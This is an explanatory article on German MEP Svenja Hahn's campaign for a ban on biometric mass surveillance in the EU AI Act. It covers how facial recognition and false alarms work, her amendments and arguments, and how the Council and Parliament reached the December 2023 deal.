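# Svenja Hahn's campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in the EU AI Act

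## Who is Svenja Hahn, and what was the dispute over biometric surveillance about?

Svenja Hahn is a German politician of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP) and has been a member of the European Parliament since 2019. She sits with Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal group, and helped negotiate the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) for the group. The Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for a larger number that it classes as high-risk. Between 2022 and 2024, Hahn argued publicly that the Act should ban identifying people by their faces or bodies in public spaces, and she criticized the exceptions that national governments wanted for their police.

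Hahn negotiated the AI Act for Renew as its shadow rapporteur in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), the role given to a negotiator whose political group does not lead on a bill in that committee. She was also Renew's coordinator on the Parliament's special committee on AI, where she organised the group's work. *Svenja Hahn MEP*, a profile published by IPAC, an international alliance of legislators, lists her as coordinator in IMCO and president of the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe (ALDE), the European party to which the FDP belongs, with both offices dating from 2024. *Newly elected ALDE Party Bureau ready to get to work* (Devereux, 2026) reported that ALDE's congress gave her a second term as president in July 2026.

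### How remote biometric identification works

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by matching their faces or other bodily traits to a database. Most of the argument was about faces, but the term also covers recognition by gait or voice, as *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, the report of a 2021 workshop, points out.

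In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a bachelor's thesis on the Act and facial recognition, Zulehner (2024) distinguishes two tasks that the same software can perform. Verification compares a face with one stored image to check that they show the same person, roughly as a phone does when someone unlocks it. Identification, which the political dispute was about, compares a face with every image in a database to find out who the person is.

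Facial recognition starts when software finds a face in a camera image and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. In the 1960s the American researcher Woody Bledsoe built such lists from twenty distances that people measured by hand, including the width of the mouth and the gap between the pupils. Modern systems determine the numbers with a neural network, a program trained on millions of photographs to pick out patterns in faces. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar templates even if the lighting or angle differs.

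The software then compares the new template with each template on a watchlist, such as a list of people the police are looking for, and scores how similar the two are. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the operator, the system reports a match. Lowering the threshold catches more people on the watchlist but also flags more strangers who happen to resemble them.

Leading companies claim accuracy close to 100 per cent, according to Zulehner, but software that accurate can still produce mostly false alarms in a crowd. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a camera in a railway station films 100,000 people in a day, the watchlist holds 1,000 faces, and ten of the people on the list walk through the station. When the software compares the faces of two different people, it wrongly reports a match only once in a million comparisons. It makes 100 million comparisons (100,000 × 1,000), so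 it produces about 100 false alarms. If it also recognises nine of the ten wanted people, the police receive about 109 alarms, of which nine, or about one in twelve, are right.

A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more wanted people. If it cut false matches to a tenth but the software found only six of the ten wanted people, the police would get 16 alarms, six of them correct, and four wanted people would pass unnoticed. Lengthening the watchlist to 10,000 faces at the original threshold would raise the day's false alarms to about 1,000. False alarms are so common because almost nobody in front of the camera is on the list, so a tiny error rate applies to a very large number of innocent people. An officer who checks each match before acting can weed out many of the mistakes, but this takes time, which may be short in a station.

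Better software would reduce these errors, but the system would still measure 100,000 faces to find ten. Much of the civil-liberties objection is to measuring all those faces.

### Real-time and retrospective identification

Police can run the comparison while the camera is filming or long afterwards. Real-time identification is remote biometric identification with no significant delay, so that officers can stop a person on the spot. Retrospective identification, or "post-remote" biometric identification in the Act, is the same technique applied later to recorded material, such as security camera footage or a witness's phone video.

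The line between them is less sharp than their names suggest. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the law, it counted short delays as real time so that police could not escape the stricter rules by waiting briefly. It did not specify how many minutes or hours make a delay "significant". The same cameras can also serve both purposes. Zulehner describes live systems that constantly match faces against a database of wanted criminals or store them temporarily in case of future investigations. Zulehner also lists the surroundings of Cologne Cathedral, streets during the G20 summit, and railway stations as German sites where police have used live recognition.

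The Commission considered real-time use more dangerous because its effects are immediate and leave little opportunity to check or correct a result. This is a fair argument about mistakes but a weaker one about surveillance. With enough stored footage, investigators can use a photograph of one person to reconstruct where she went over several weeks, including which demonstration she joined or which doctor she visited, even if nobody suspected her of anything when the cameras recorded her.

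### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Article 5 listed the practices it wanted to prohibit, including the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The Commission gave its reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. It warned that such use may affect the private life of much of the population, "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and deter people from exercising their freedom of assembly (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2021)206*).

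"Publicly accessible" covered any physical place open to the public, regardless of who owned it or whether visitors needed a ticket. This included streets, shops, cinemas and most transport infrastructure. It normally excluded homes, offices and factories, and it did not cover online spaces.

The ban came with three exceptions. Police could use real-time identification where it was strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

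- a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
- the detection, location, identification or prosecution of a person suspected of a serious crime.

The Commission based the third exception on the 32 types of offence in the EU's rules on the European arrest warrant, and also required that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned. The list includes murder and terrorism, but also fraud and product piracy. The Commission acknowledged in the recitals that live identification would be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" for the different offences.

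Under the Commission's text, each use needed prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, who had to find it necessary and proportionate. The police also had to observe limits on the time, the area and the persons covered. In a justified emergency, they could begin without authorisation and request it during or after the use. The exceptions would have applied only in member states that wrote them into national law. A member state could allow real-time police use for all three purposes or only some of them, or it could allow none and keep a complete ban on such use.

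The ban had larger gaps than its exceptions. It did not cover retrospective identification, which the Commission classified as high-risk, so it stayed legal as long as the systems met requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The Commission said it chose this classification because technical inaccuracies can lead to biased results, particularly with regard to age, ethnicity, sex or disability. The ban also did not cover private use, such as a shopkeeper or stadium operator scanning visitors' faces, or use by public authorities for purposes other than law enforcement. Both remained subject to the EU's existing data protection law, which restricts the processing of biometric data. Other prohibitions in Article 5 covered the sale of a system as well as its use, but this one covered only use, so companies could have gone on selling real-time systems in the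 EU.

Three related technologies came up repeatedly in the same debate, and the proposal treated each of them differently:

| Technology | Meaning | Treatment in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | AI that infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as facial expression or voice | No ban; high-risk when police or border authorities use it |
| Social scoring | Rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in a way that leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantage | Ban for public authorities and those acting for them; no ban for private companies |
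| Predictive policing | AI that estimates who will offend, or where crime will occur | No ban; high-risk when police use it to predict offences by profiling people |

### The objections to the proposal

The day before the Commission announced its proposal, 40 members of the Parliament demanded that the EU outlaw facial recognition and similar biometric techniques in public places, according to Biometric Update's *EU restricts law enforcement use of public biometrics with new AI rules*. Civil-society groups had already been campaigning under the name Reclaim Your Face against what they called biometric mass surveillance, meaning the biometric monitoring of people in public without individual suspicion. The Act does not define the term. One of the groups, European Digital Rights (EDRi), complained in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* that the draft acknowledged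 the threat but left most cases of it legal. The EU's data protection authorities also called for a ban on biometric AI surveillance in a joint opinion of 18 June 2021, as Pingen (2021) reported in *EDPB/EDPS Joint Opinion on Commission's AI Proposal*.

The argument for letting police use the technology is that it might prevent or solve crimes. Zulehner traces much of its spread to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A camera at the airport in Portland, Maine, had photographed two of the hijackers that day, and people later asked whether facial recognition could have stopped them. As with every use of this kind, it could have worked only if their faces had already been on a watchlist. Missing children and known fugitives often are on one, and the Commission's exceptions covered such cases.

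When the draft reached the legislators, they therefore had to decide whether police should have any exceptions for real-time identification, and whether the ban should extend to recorded footage and to private operators.

### How the proposal became law

The AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission drafts such laws, but both the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to adopt them. Neither could therefore impose its view on biometric identification on the other.

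In the Parliament, a bill goes first to a committee, where a rapporteur drafts the Parliament's changes and negotiates compromises with the shadow rapporteurs of the other groups. The AI Act had two lead committees, IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE). *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021) lists Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, as rapporteur in IMCO and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Hahn's group, Renew, as rapporteur in LIBE. Hahn's counterparts included Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune of the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes Germany's CDU and CSU.

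After the committees vote, the full Parliament adopts its negotiating position, and the national governments agree on theirs in the Council. Neither position has legal force, so a ban in the Parliament's position is only a demand. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiate the text of the law in closed talks called the trilogue, and both Parliament and Council must approve the result.

Most of the dates come from the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a page that tracks the bill through the institutions. The date of the committee vote comes from Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2023), and the start date of the bans comes from the European Commission's *AI Act*.

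- **21 April 2021:** the Commission publishes its proposal.
- **December 2022:** the Council adopts its position.
- **May 2023:** IMCO and LIBE vote on the Parliament's text.
- **June 2023:** the full Parliament adopts its position, and the trilogue begins.
- **9 December 2023:** the negotiators reach a provisional agreement.
- **March and May 2024:** the Parliament and then the Council approve the Act.
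- **August 2024:** the Act enters into force.
- **February 2025:** the first bans take effect, including the one on real-time police identification.

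## What did Hahn want banned, and why?

In 2022 Hahn wanted the AI Act to ban all police use of real-time identification in public spaces, without the three exceptions the Commission had proposed. She also wanted to ban social scoring and AI that predicts which people will commit crimes. Her amendments left retrospective identification and emotion recognition legal under conditions, although her public calls for a ban on "biometric surveillance" sounded broader. She wanted light rules for most other AI.

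### What she said in public

Foo reported in *EU rules must focus on AI benefits not curbs, lawmaker says* that Hahn favoured a ban on biometric surveillance and social scoring, but did not give Hahn's reasons. Hahn told Reuters on 22 March 2022 that lawmakers should take "a general positive approach towards artificial intelligence" and that the regulation needed to be "innovation friendly". The Parliament's special committee on AI adopted its final report the same day (Pingen, 2022, *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*).

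Three weeks later she gave an interview to eco, a German internet industry association. In eco's *The Parliamentary View* (2022), she accused conservatives of "spreading their surveillance fantasies", such as biometric monitoring in public spaces, and the political left of trying to regulate AI "down to the smallest detail".

She argued the case at more length on 8 November 2022, at an event in the Parliament with the Reclaim Your Face coalition, which by then had 76 member organisations. The programme, Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022), gives the date and lists her among ten members of the Parliament who hosted it. Patrick Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party, moderated the event, and his *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* includes parts of the speeches.

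Hahn told the campaigners that she did not take a ban in the final law for granted, because "it is the Member States that want these tools". She asked them to build public pressure in their own countries. She said that only Germany opposed the technology in the Council, because of its coalition agreement. Her party had signed that agreement in 2021 with the Social Democrats and the Greens. Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition* reported that the agreement supported an EU ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces.

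When the lead committees adopted the Parliament's text on 11 May 2023, ALDE Party (2023) published a statement in which Hahn, then its vice-president, called the proposed ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces "a liberal win". On Twitter she used the campaigners' term, "biometric mass surveillance". She did not specify in any of these statements whether the ban should cover recorded footage or private operators.

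### What her amendments would have changed

The amendments she signed in 2022 are more exact. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's legislative work, lists them in *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Members often sign amendments jointly. *97 Amendments of Sophia IN 'T VELD related to 2021/0106(COD)*, Parltrack's list for a Dutch member of Renew, includes two of the same texts, one on real-time identification and one on predicting offenders. The amendments are good evidence of what Hahn supported, but she may not have written them herself.

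Hahn sought a complete ban on real-time biometric identification by police. In March 2022, she signed amendments in the Legal Affairs Committee to delete all three of the Commission's exceptions, including the one for missing children. In June, she signed amendments with the same deletions in the two lead committees. She also struck out the rules on authorisation by a judge and the right of member states to allow exceptions, because no police use would have remained legal. Parltrack's text of the amendments runs deleted and retained words together, so it is unclear from that text whether the ban would also have covered private operators such as shops.

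Hahn's amendments would have kept retrospective identification legal as a high-risk use, much as the Commission's draft did. Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* counted 24 members whose amendments of June 2022 banned both real-time and retrospective identification, and 18 who proposed a complete ban for real-time use only. Tudorache, Renew's rapporteur, also left recorded footage out of his proposed ban. The committee text that Hahn welcomed in May 2023 went further than her amendments by banning retrospective identification, with an exception for law enforcement, according to the European Parliament's announcement of the vote. In January 2024, Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker* reported, she objected to police using it without court approval, which was a call for a safeguard rather than a ban.

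Her amendments would have regulated emotion recognition more widely without banning it. Hahn signed an amendment that would have extended the high-risk category from police and border use to any system that draws conclusions from biometric data, tone of voice or body language in ways that affect people's rights. Software that judged job applicants' honesty from their voices could then have counted as high-risk. A recital she signed also called for an independent body to check such systems. The Parliament later sought to ban some emotion recognition, according to *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*, an article in the legal journal eucrim. Hahn did not mention emotion recognition in her comments in the ALDE statement.

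Hahn supported the Commission's ban on social scoring, and her amendment would have extended it to stop authorities from using a score to reward people in an unrelated area. For example, a town could not have moved residents up the housing queue for always paying their parking fines.

Hahn wanted to ban predictive policing of individuals, meaning AI that uses profiling, personality traits or past crimes to estimate whether someone will offend or reoffend. The Commission had only classified such systems as high-risk. According to the recital accompanying the ban, they risk discrimination, violate human dignity and conflict with the presumption of innocence. The ban did not cover software that forecasts where crime will occur using only records of past incidents.

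Another amendment prohibited AI that monitors private messages in general, along with any measure that would undermine end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message.

The campaigners also wanted to stop the use of cameras to analyse behaviour, for instance to alert the police when someone moves unusually. A ban on identification does not cover such software, because it can work without identifying anyone. In June 2023 Breyer, Daly and colleagues (2023), in *Amendment 1*, proposed to prohibit it in publicly accessible spaces. Karen Melchior of Renew signed the amendment but Hahn did not, which does not prove that she opposed the idea. In November 2024 she joined Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, in asking the Commission whether a government could cite national security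 to justify using facial recognition on people behaving suspiciously around schools.

Sergey Lagodinsky, who negotiated the Act for the Greens in LIBE, had described the disagreement at the event in November 2022. He said Renew's members agreed on a ban on mass surveillance but had not yet accepted the need for "a catalogue", meaning a longer list of prohibited practices. He called this "the new field of battle". Other speakers wanted the list to include emotion recognition, polygraphs, behavioural analysis and crowd control. Lagodinsky's remark was about Renew as a whole and only partly fits Hahn, who had already signed proposals to ban predicting offenders and monitoring private messages, but none to ban emotion recognition.

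### Why she wanted the ban

Hahn made three arguments in her November 2022 speech, but only one of them is a good argument for a ban without exceptions.

She began by pointing to China, Iran and Russia, where, she said, governments used AI for repression, social scoring and total surveillance, including against minorities. In May 2023 she repeated the point about China and said that facial recognition for surveillance "has no place in a liberal democracy". The comparison shows what a government unrestrained by courts or newspapers can do with the technology, and it is a good reason to forbid permanent monitoring of everyone. But it does not show that letting police search one railway station for one afternoon, with a court's permission, would lead to the same result. A conservative could condemn Chinese practice and still defend the Commission's exceptions, so the comparison alone supports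 strict limits but not a complete ban.

Hahn also argued that European governments were using the technology "claiming to have good intentions", but that "the line is very thin". She names no country or case in the published part of her speech. Her worry is plausible, though, because police need the same cameras and software to find a kidnapped child as to find the organisers of a protest, and only the watchlist differs. The Commission's exception for suspects also went well beyond emergencies, covering fraud and product piracy. If courts cannot hold police to the permitted purposes, her worry is an argument for removing the exceptions altogether. Otherwise, a shorter list of offences and an independent check of every watchlist would address it.

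Hahn's argument about democracy inside the EU supports a complete ban more strongly than her other arguments do. She said that some member states were already working against democratic principles and that nobody could assume Europe's democracies would last forever. Her point implies that a later government would inherit the cameras, databases and trained officers that an earlier one had acquired for a good cause. Requiring a judge's approval would then offer little protection, because a government that dismantles democracy usually tries to control the courts too. The Commission's draft also let each member state choose which exceptions to adopt, so the governments Hahn distrusted most could have adopted all three.

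No single government can repeal a ban in EU law. A determined government could still buy the systems and ignore the ban, but it would have to start from scratch, and other countries could spot the breach more easily. The same reasoning applies to recorded footage. If police may keep recordings and search them for faces, a later government could find out who attended a demonstration years before. Hahn's argument therefore supports a wider ban than the one in her amendments.

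### The public-security objection

The EPP objected that a ban without exceptions would deny police the technology in the cases where people most wanted them to have it. In the Parliament's debate of 13 June 2023, the French member Geoffroy Didier accused other groups of putting ideology before safety and "refusing to use artificial intelligence to protect children", catch criminals and prevent terrorism. His Dutch colleague Jeroen Lenaers called the Commission's proposal "very balanced", according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act', EPP lobbying*. The EPP had proposed amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions.

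A missing child is a hard case for supporters of a complete ban. At the imaginary station with 100,000 passers-by a day, the same software would raise about one false alarm every ten days if the watchlist held only the child's photograph. A judge could limit the search to that station and a single day, and the police could delete everyone else's data immediately. Hahn's amendments would have made even this search illegal.

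Hahn did not discuss this case in the published part of her speech or in her 2022 interviews, although she had signed the deletion of the exception for missing children. Her argument about democracy provides an answer: even the narrowest search requires an installed network that a later government could use for wider searches. When she spoke about the conservatives, she mostly attacked their motives. In the ALDE statement she again dismissed their "surveillance wishes", which does not help a parent whose child is missing. Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists one plenary speech by her on the Act, without a date or text, and Agence Europe's report of the June debate does not quote her.

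Her allies answered the EPP more directly. In a press release of 7 June 2023, Breyer argued that real-time surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack, that up to 99 per cent of its alarms were false and that a court order was "a mere formality". He added that the exceptions would permit surveillance almost everywhere, because police are always looking for thousands of victims and suspects.

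Breyer's last point is his strongest, and it explains when his figure for false alarms would apply. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist instead of one, the imaginary station produces about 1,000 false alarms a day. If another nine alarms are correct, more than 99 per cent of all alarms are wrong. Whether the EPP's exceptions were narrow therefore depended on how many searches police ran at once, and the Commission's draft set no maximum. Breyer's claim about terrorist attacks is weaker. Police may have had few opportunities to prevent an attack this way, and the claim does not show whether the technology can find missing children.

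Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian social democrat, replied in the debate that people who wanted to hide would succeed and that innocent people would suffer. Terrorists can wear masks, but his argument does not cover searches for lost children, who have no reason to hide. At the event in November 2022, the German social democrat Birgit Sippel had objected on principle, rejecting biometric surveillance even if it made no errors. Her position is closest to Hahn's, which also does not depend on the software making mistakes. Both have to accept that a complete ban would sometimes prevent a search that could have helped someone.

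### Few bans and light rules for the rest

Hahn wanted bans on some uses of AI but opposed regulating it broadly. She distinguished uses that threaten human rights and democracy, which she wanted to stop, from harmless ones such as music recommendations. She told eco that overregulating harmless applications was "the biggest killer of innovation", and she favoured "narrow framework laws". She told Reuters that the Act should not bring in matters from the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. Axel Voss of the EPP made a similar complaint about overlapping laws in the June 2023 debate, so on this subject she was closer to the conservatives than to many of her allies against surveillance.

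Several of her amendments would have eased the burden on companies. She wanted to double the period before the Act applied, from 24 to 48 months. The original developer of a general-purpose AI system, one that can perform many different tasks, would have had to meet only the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most other duties would have fallen on whoever adapted the system to a specific high-risk use. She also signed an amendment to cut the maximum fine for breaking the Act's bans from €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover to €20 million or 4 per cent.

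By May 2023 Hahn was presenting the two aims as one liberal programme. She said in the ALDE statement that Parliament, in its text, had resisted both the conservatives' wish for surveillance and "left-wing fantasies of over-regulation". She credited liberal pressure with securing quality standards for systems like ChatGPT instead of bans or a blanket high-risk classification. She also welcomed more room for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under the authorities' supervision.

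The two aims fit together as long as the Act bans the dangerous uses. Hahn's amendments did not ban retrospective identification, which was also dangerous, so her lighter rules would have applied to it. One amendment would have made systems in the listed areas high-risk only if the provider's own assessment showed that significant harm was likely, although a recital she signed described remote biometric identification as high-risk without that condition. Another would have deleted the requirement that the systems' logs record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the images that produced a match and the people who checked the result. A court would need these records to establish whether police had misused a search.

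## How did the Parliament adopt the ban, and what did the governments win back?

The Parliament voted in June 2023 to ban real-time identification in public spaces without exceptions. Six months later, in the trilogue, the governments won back exceptions that let police use it to look for certain victims, respond to a terrorist threat or search for people suspected of listed crimes. The governments also accepted limits on retrospective identification that were in neither the Commission's draft nor Hahn's amendments.

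### The resolution of October 2021

The Parliament had already taken a side when Hahn signed her amendments to the AI Act. On 6 October 2021 it adopted a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. According to the official summary, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), members wanted the Commission to stop any biometric data processing for law enforcement that leads to mass surveillance in public areas. They also called for bans on mass-scale scoring of individuals and on private facial recognition databases such as Clearview AI's.

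The resolution was more cautious on police facial recognition in general, calling for a moratorium until the technology respected fundamental rights. It exempted systems that police use only to identify victims of crime. That exemption could have covered a facial recognition search for an abducted child, which Hahn's 2022 amendments would have made illegal.

Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reported that some EPP members had tried to delete the call for a ban on mass surveillance. Breyer said in Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban* that 403 members voted to keep the passage, 259 voted to strike it and 30 abstained. Rogal's *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (2021) reported that in the final vote, all Renew, Social Democrat and Green members supported the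 resolution, while all but seven EPP members opposed it. The home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, was closer to the EPP. She credited digital technology with the quick arrest of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries, and denied that Europe had to choose between protecting rights and protecting lives.

Renew was therefore united against "mass surveillance" by the autumn of 2021. But a member could vote against mass surveillance and still want police to be able to search a station for one suspect with a judge's permission. In the AI Act, the group had to decide whether to allow such searches.

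### How Renew came to support a complete ban

Early in 2022, Renew's co-rapporteur, Dragoş Tudorache, opposed a ban in the AI Act because he saw a legitimate role for facial recognition in law enforcement. By September he had changed his mind. "The mood has changed," he told Politico, adding that a majority of his group now supported a ban. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*, which summarised the interview, noted that the Greens and Social Democrats already supported one, so the ban now had a majority in the Parliament.

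Tudorache explained that Renew had looked at the matter more closely and concluded that exemptions for specific police cases would make for "very difficult control and accountability". This argument is narrower than Hahn's warning that a future government could inherit the cameras. It depends on whether courts and regulators can check how police use an exemption, so better checks could in principle answer it.

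Hahn had already signed amendments deleting all the exceptions, most recently in the two lead committees in June 2022, three months before Tudorache announced the change. She took this position before most of her group did, but there is no public evidence of how much she contributed to the change. She told Politico, cautiously, that negotiations were still going on and that the Parliament would try to settle its position by the end of the year, but it took until June 2023.

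The other co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, saw the ban partly as a bargaining position. At the campaigners' event in November 2022, documented by Patrick Breyer, he argued that the Parliament had to propose a "very comprehensive" ban because the governments disagreed with it so strongly. He wanted it to cover public and private operators, and both live and recorded images.

### The Council's position of December 2022

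The governments were moving in the opposite direction. In September 2022 some of them were pushing to add to the Commission's exceptions by letting police use real-time identification against substantial threats to critical infrastructure. On 6 December the Council adopted its position, which would have allowed police to identify people biometrically in public spaces when strictly necessary. The position also banned social scoring, according to Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act*. The European Consumer Organisation complained that the text did too little about companies using facial recognition in public areas.

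Retrospective identification stayed legal as a high-risk use. The Council normally required two people to check a match separately before anyone acted on it, but let national law waive this for police and border authorities where the check would be disproportionate. It also exempted these authorities from registering their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, which would have made it hard for outsiders to learn which police forces were searching recordings for faces.

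### Did Germany keep to its coalition agreement?

Hahn's remark to the campaigners that only Germany opposed the technology in the Council was true of real-time identification but not of retrospective identification.

Her party had signed the *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025*, the coalition agreement of November 2021. Its section on digital technologies requires that European law rule out biometric recognition in public spaces and automated scoring of people by the state. The section makes no distinction between live and recorded images. Another passage, which EDRi's *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021) quotes in English, rejects "the use of biometric recording for surveillance purposes". This is narrower, because a government can say that it records or analyses faces for another purpose.

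The German government sent the Council a submission dated 8 November 2022, the day of Hahn's speech, which the civil-rights group Digitalcourage later published. Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) reported that the government insisted European law must not exclude retrospective identification from recorded material, for instance in the analysis of evidence. This was nearly the opposite of the coalition agreement, in which the three governing parties had demanded that European law exclude biometric recognition in public spaces. Hahn may not have known about the submission when she spoke.

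Members of the Left party later asked the government to justify itself. The government denied any breach of the agreement in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (2023). It quoted only the narrower passage, on surveillance purposes, and added that any use by German authorities would still need a legal basis compatible with the constitution. That requirement protects people in Germany, but the agreement had called for a rule at European level, which would also have bound governments with weaker constitutional courts.

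The government could have made a better case by arguing that "recognition in public spaces" meant live cameras and didn't cover a detective searching a witness's video for a murderer's face. Many voters would probably agree. But investigators can also search weeks of station footage for one person's movements, and the agreement contained no exception for that.

Germany also voted for the Council's position, which passed unanimously, and attached a statement that the text could be improved. A German vote against it would not have stopped it, since the Council adopts such laws by qualified majority, but would have made the disagreement clear. By the time Germany's coalition published its agreement, Belgium and Slovakia had also expressed support for a ban, according to a Politico report cited by Biometric Update.

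On some other issues, Germany was closer to the Parliament than to the Council. According to documents described in Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*, it wanted to ban AI that replaces judges in assessing whether someone will offend, and to ban authorities' use of polygraphs and emotion recognition. By August 2023 the government was less definite. When asked whether it supported treating emotion recognition as merely high-risk, it replied that it was still deciding.

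Germany's position on biometric identification nearly matched Hahn's amendments, and both fell short of her party's coalition agreement.

### The votes of May and June 2023

The IMCO and LIBE committees adopted the Parliament's text on 11 May 2023. In a separate vote, they rejected an EPP amendment on biometric identification, but the EPP obtained a compromise that allowed police to use retrospective identification with a court's permission. Other groups therefore thought the matter was settled, and Agence Europe reported surprise in the Parliament when the EPP reopened it in early June with amendments that would have restored the Commission's exceptions for real-time use.

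In the debate on 13 June, Tudorache ruled out any such concession: "We do not want mass surveillance or facial recognition throughout the EU." Breyer warned that supporters of the exceptions would hand "authoritarian governments of the present and the future an unprecedented weapon of oppression". His warning was a sharper version of Hahn's argument that nobody could count on Europe's democracies lasting forever.

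On 14 June the Parliament rejected the exceptions and adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The vote covered the entire law, including its rules for ChatGPT and for companies, so it doesn't measure support for a complete ban on real-time identification. Some members who had wanted exceptions probably voted for the law anyway. The Commission's executive vice-president, Margrethe Vestager, still favoured exceptions, telling the BBC after the vote that police should be able to use real-time facial recognition in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children.

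The text went further than the Commission's draft in several ways, which Pingen (2023), in *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*, sets out:

- It banned real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, with no exception for the police. The ban no longer applied only to law enforcement, so a shop or stadium could not have used the technology either.
- It banned retrospective identification, except when police were prosecuting a serious crime and a judge had authorised the search.
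- It banned emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. Other uses remained legal but high-risk.
- It banned systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, and the untargeted collection of faces from the internet or security cameras to build databases.

The Parliament also voted to ban predictive policing. Its ban on biometric surveillance was complete only for real-time identification, though journalists often called it a "full ban". After a murder in a railway station, police could still have asked a judge for permission to search the recordings for the suspect's face, but they could not have done this to find someone who had sprayed graffiti on a train.

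### What the governments demanded in December 2023

The trilogue ended with a marathon session from 6 to 8 December. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI fairly quickly and then fought over the bans and the police exceptions. Henning published the text the Council put forward in *The Member States' Wish List*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

On real-time identification, the Council's text was narrower than the Commission's draft. Police could have searched for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, but no longer for missing people in general. They could have searched for suspects in 19 types of offence instead of 32. The list no longer included fraud or product piracy, but it did include computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods. The maximum sentence for the offence had to be at least four years, up from three. Only a judicial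 authority could approve a search. In an emergency, police could start without approval, but they had to request it within 48 hours and delete the results if the judge refused. According to a note in the document, this part was based on discussions with the other institutions, so it does not purely reflect what governments wanted.

The Council gave up much less in other areas:

- **Retrospective identification** would have remained a high-risk use. Users would have had to notify the authorities that they had such a system, but would not have needed a judge's permission to search for someone.
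- **Emotion recognition** would have been illegal only at work and in education, and even there the Council wanted exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Police and border guards could have continued to use it.
- **Predictive policing** would have been illegal only if police opened an investigation into a person solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without a meaningful human assessment. A police force could have avoided the ban by having an officer review the result.
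- **Sorting people by sensitive traits** from biometric data would have been legal if a trait, such as religion or political opinion, had a direct link to a specific crime or threat.

The Parliament's side became divided. Tudorache apparently supported the Council's list for a time, a little over a year after arguing that exceptions would be too hard to control. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the Social Democrats' leader in the Parliament, whose party governed Spain. Spain held the Council's presidency and wanted a deal before its term ended. Benifei resisted, and the Parliament's negotiators finally agreed on counter-demands with more bans.

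### The deal

The two sides reached agreement late on 8 December, and Hahn and the other negotiators announced it over the following hours. The table compares the deal with the earlier positions, using the Parliament's press release because the final wording did not yet exist.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
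| Real-time identification | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for police, with exceptions where strictly necessary | Complete ban | Ban for police, with exceptions for certain victims, terrorist threats and suspects of listed crimes |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk | High-risk | Ban, except for police in serious crime cases with a judge's authorisation | Police may search only for a person convicted or suspected of a serious crime |
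| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border authorities | High-risk | Ban in policing, border management, work and education | Ban in work and education |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Predictive policing | High-risk | High-risk | Ban | Ban of uncertain scope |

The governments mainly won exceptions for real-time identification and the freedom for police and border authorities to use emotion recognition, while the Parliament gained most on retrospective identification. The press release also mentioned prior judicial authorisation for biometric identification by police. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the FDP-led German Justice Ministry told a German parliamentary committee on 13 December that, as far as his ministry had heard, this would also cover recorded footage. He called it an important barrier against loopholes. Hahn said in January 2024 that the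 later text had dropped it.

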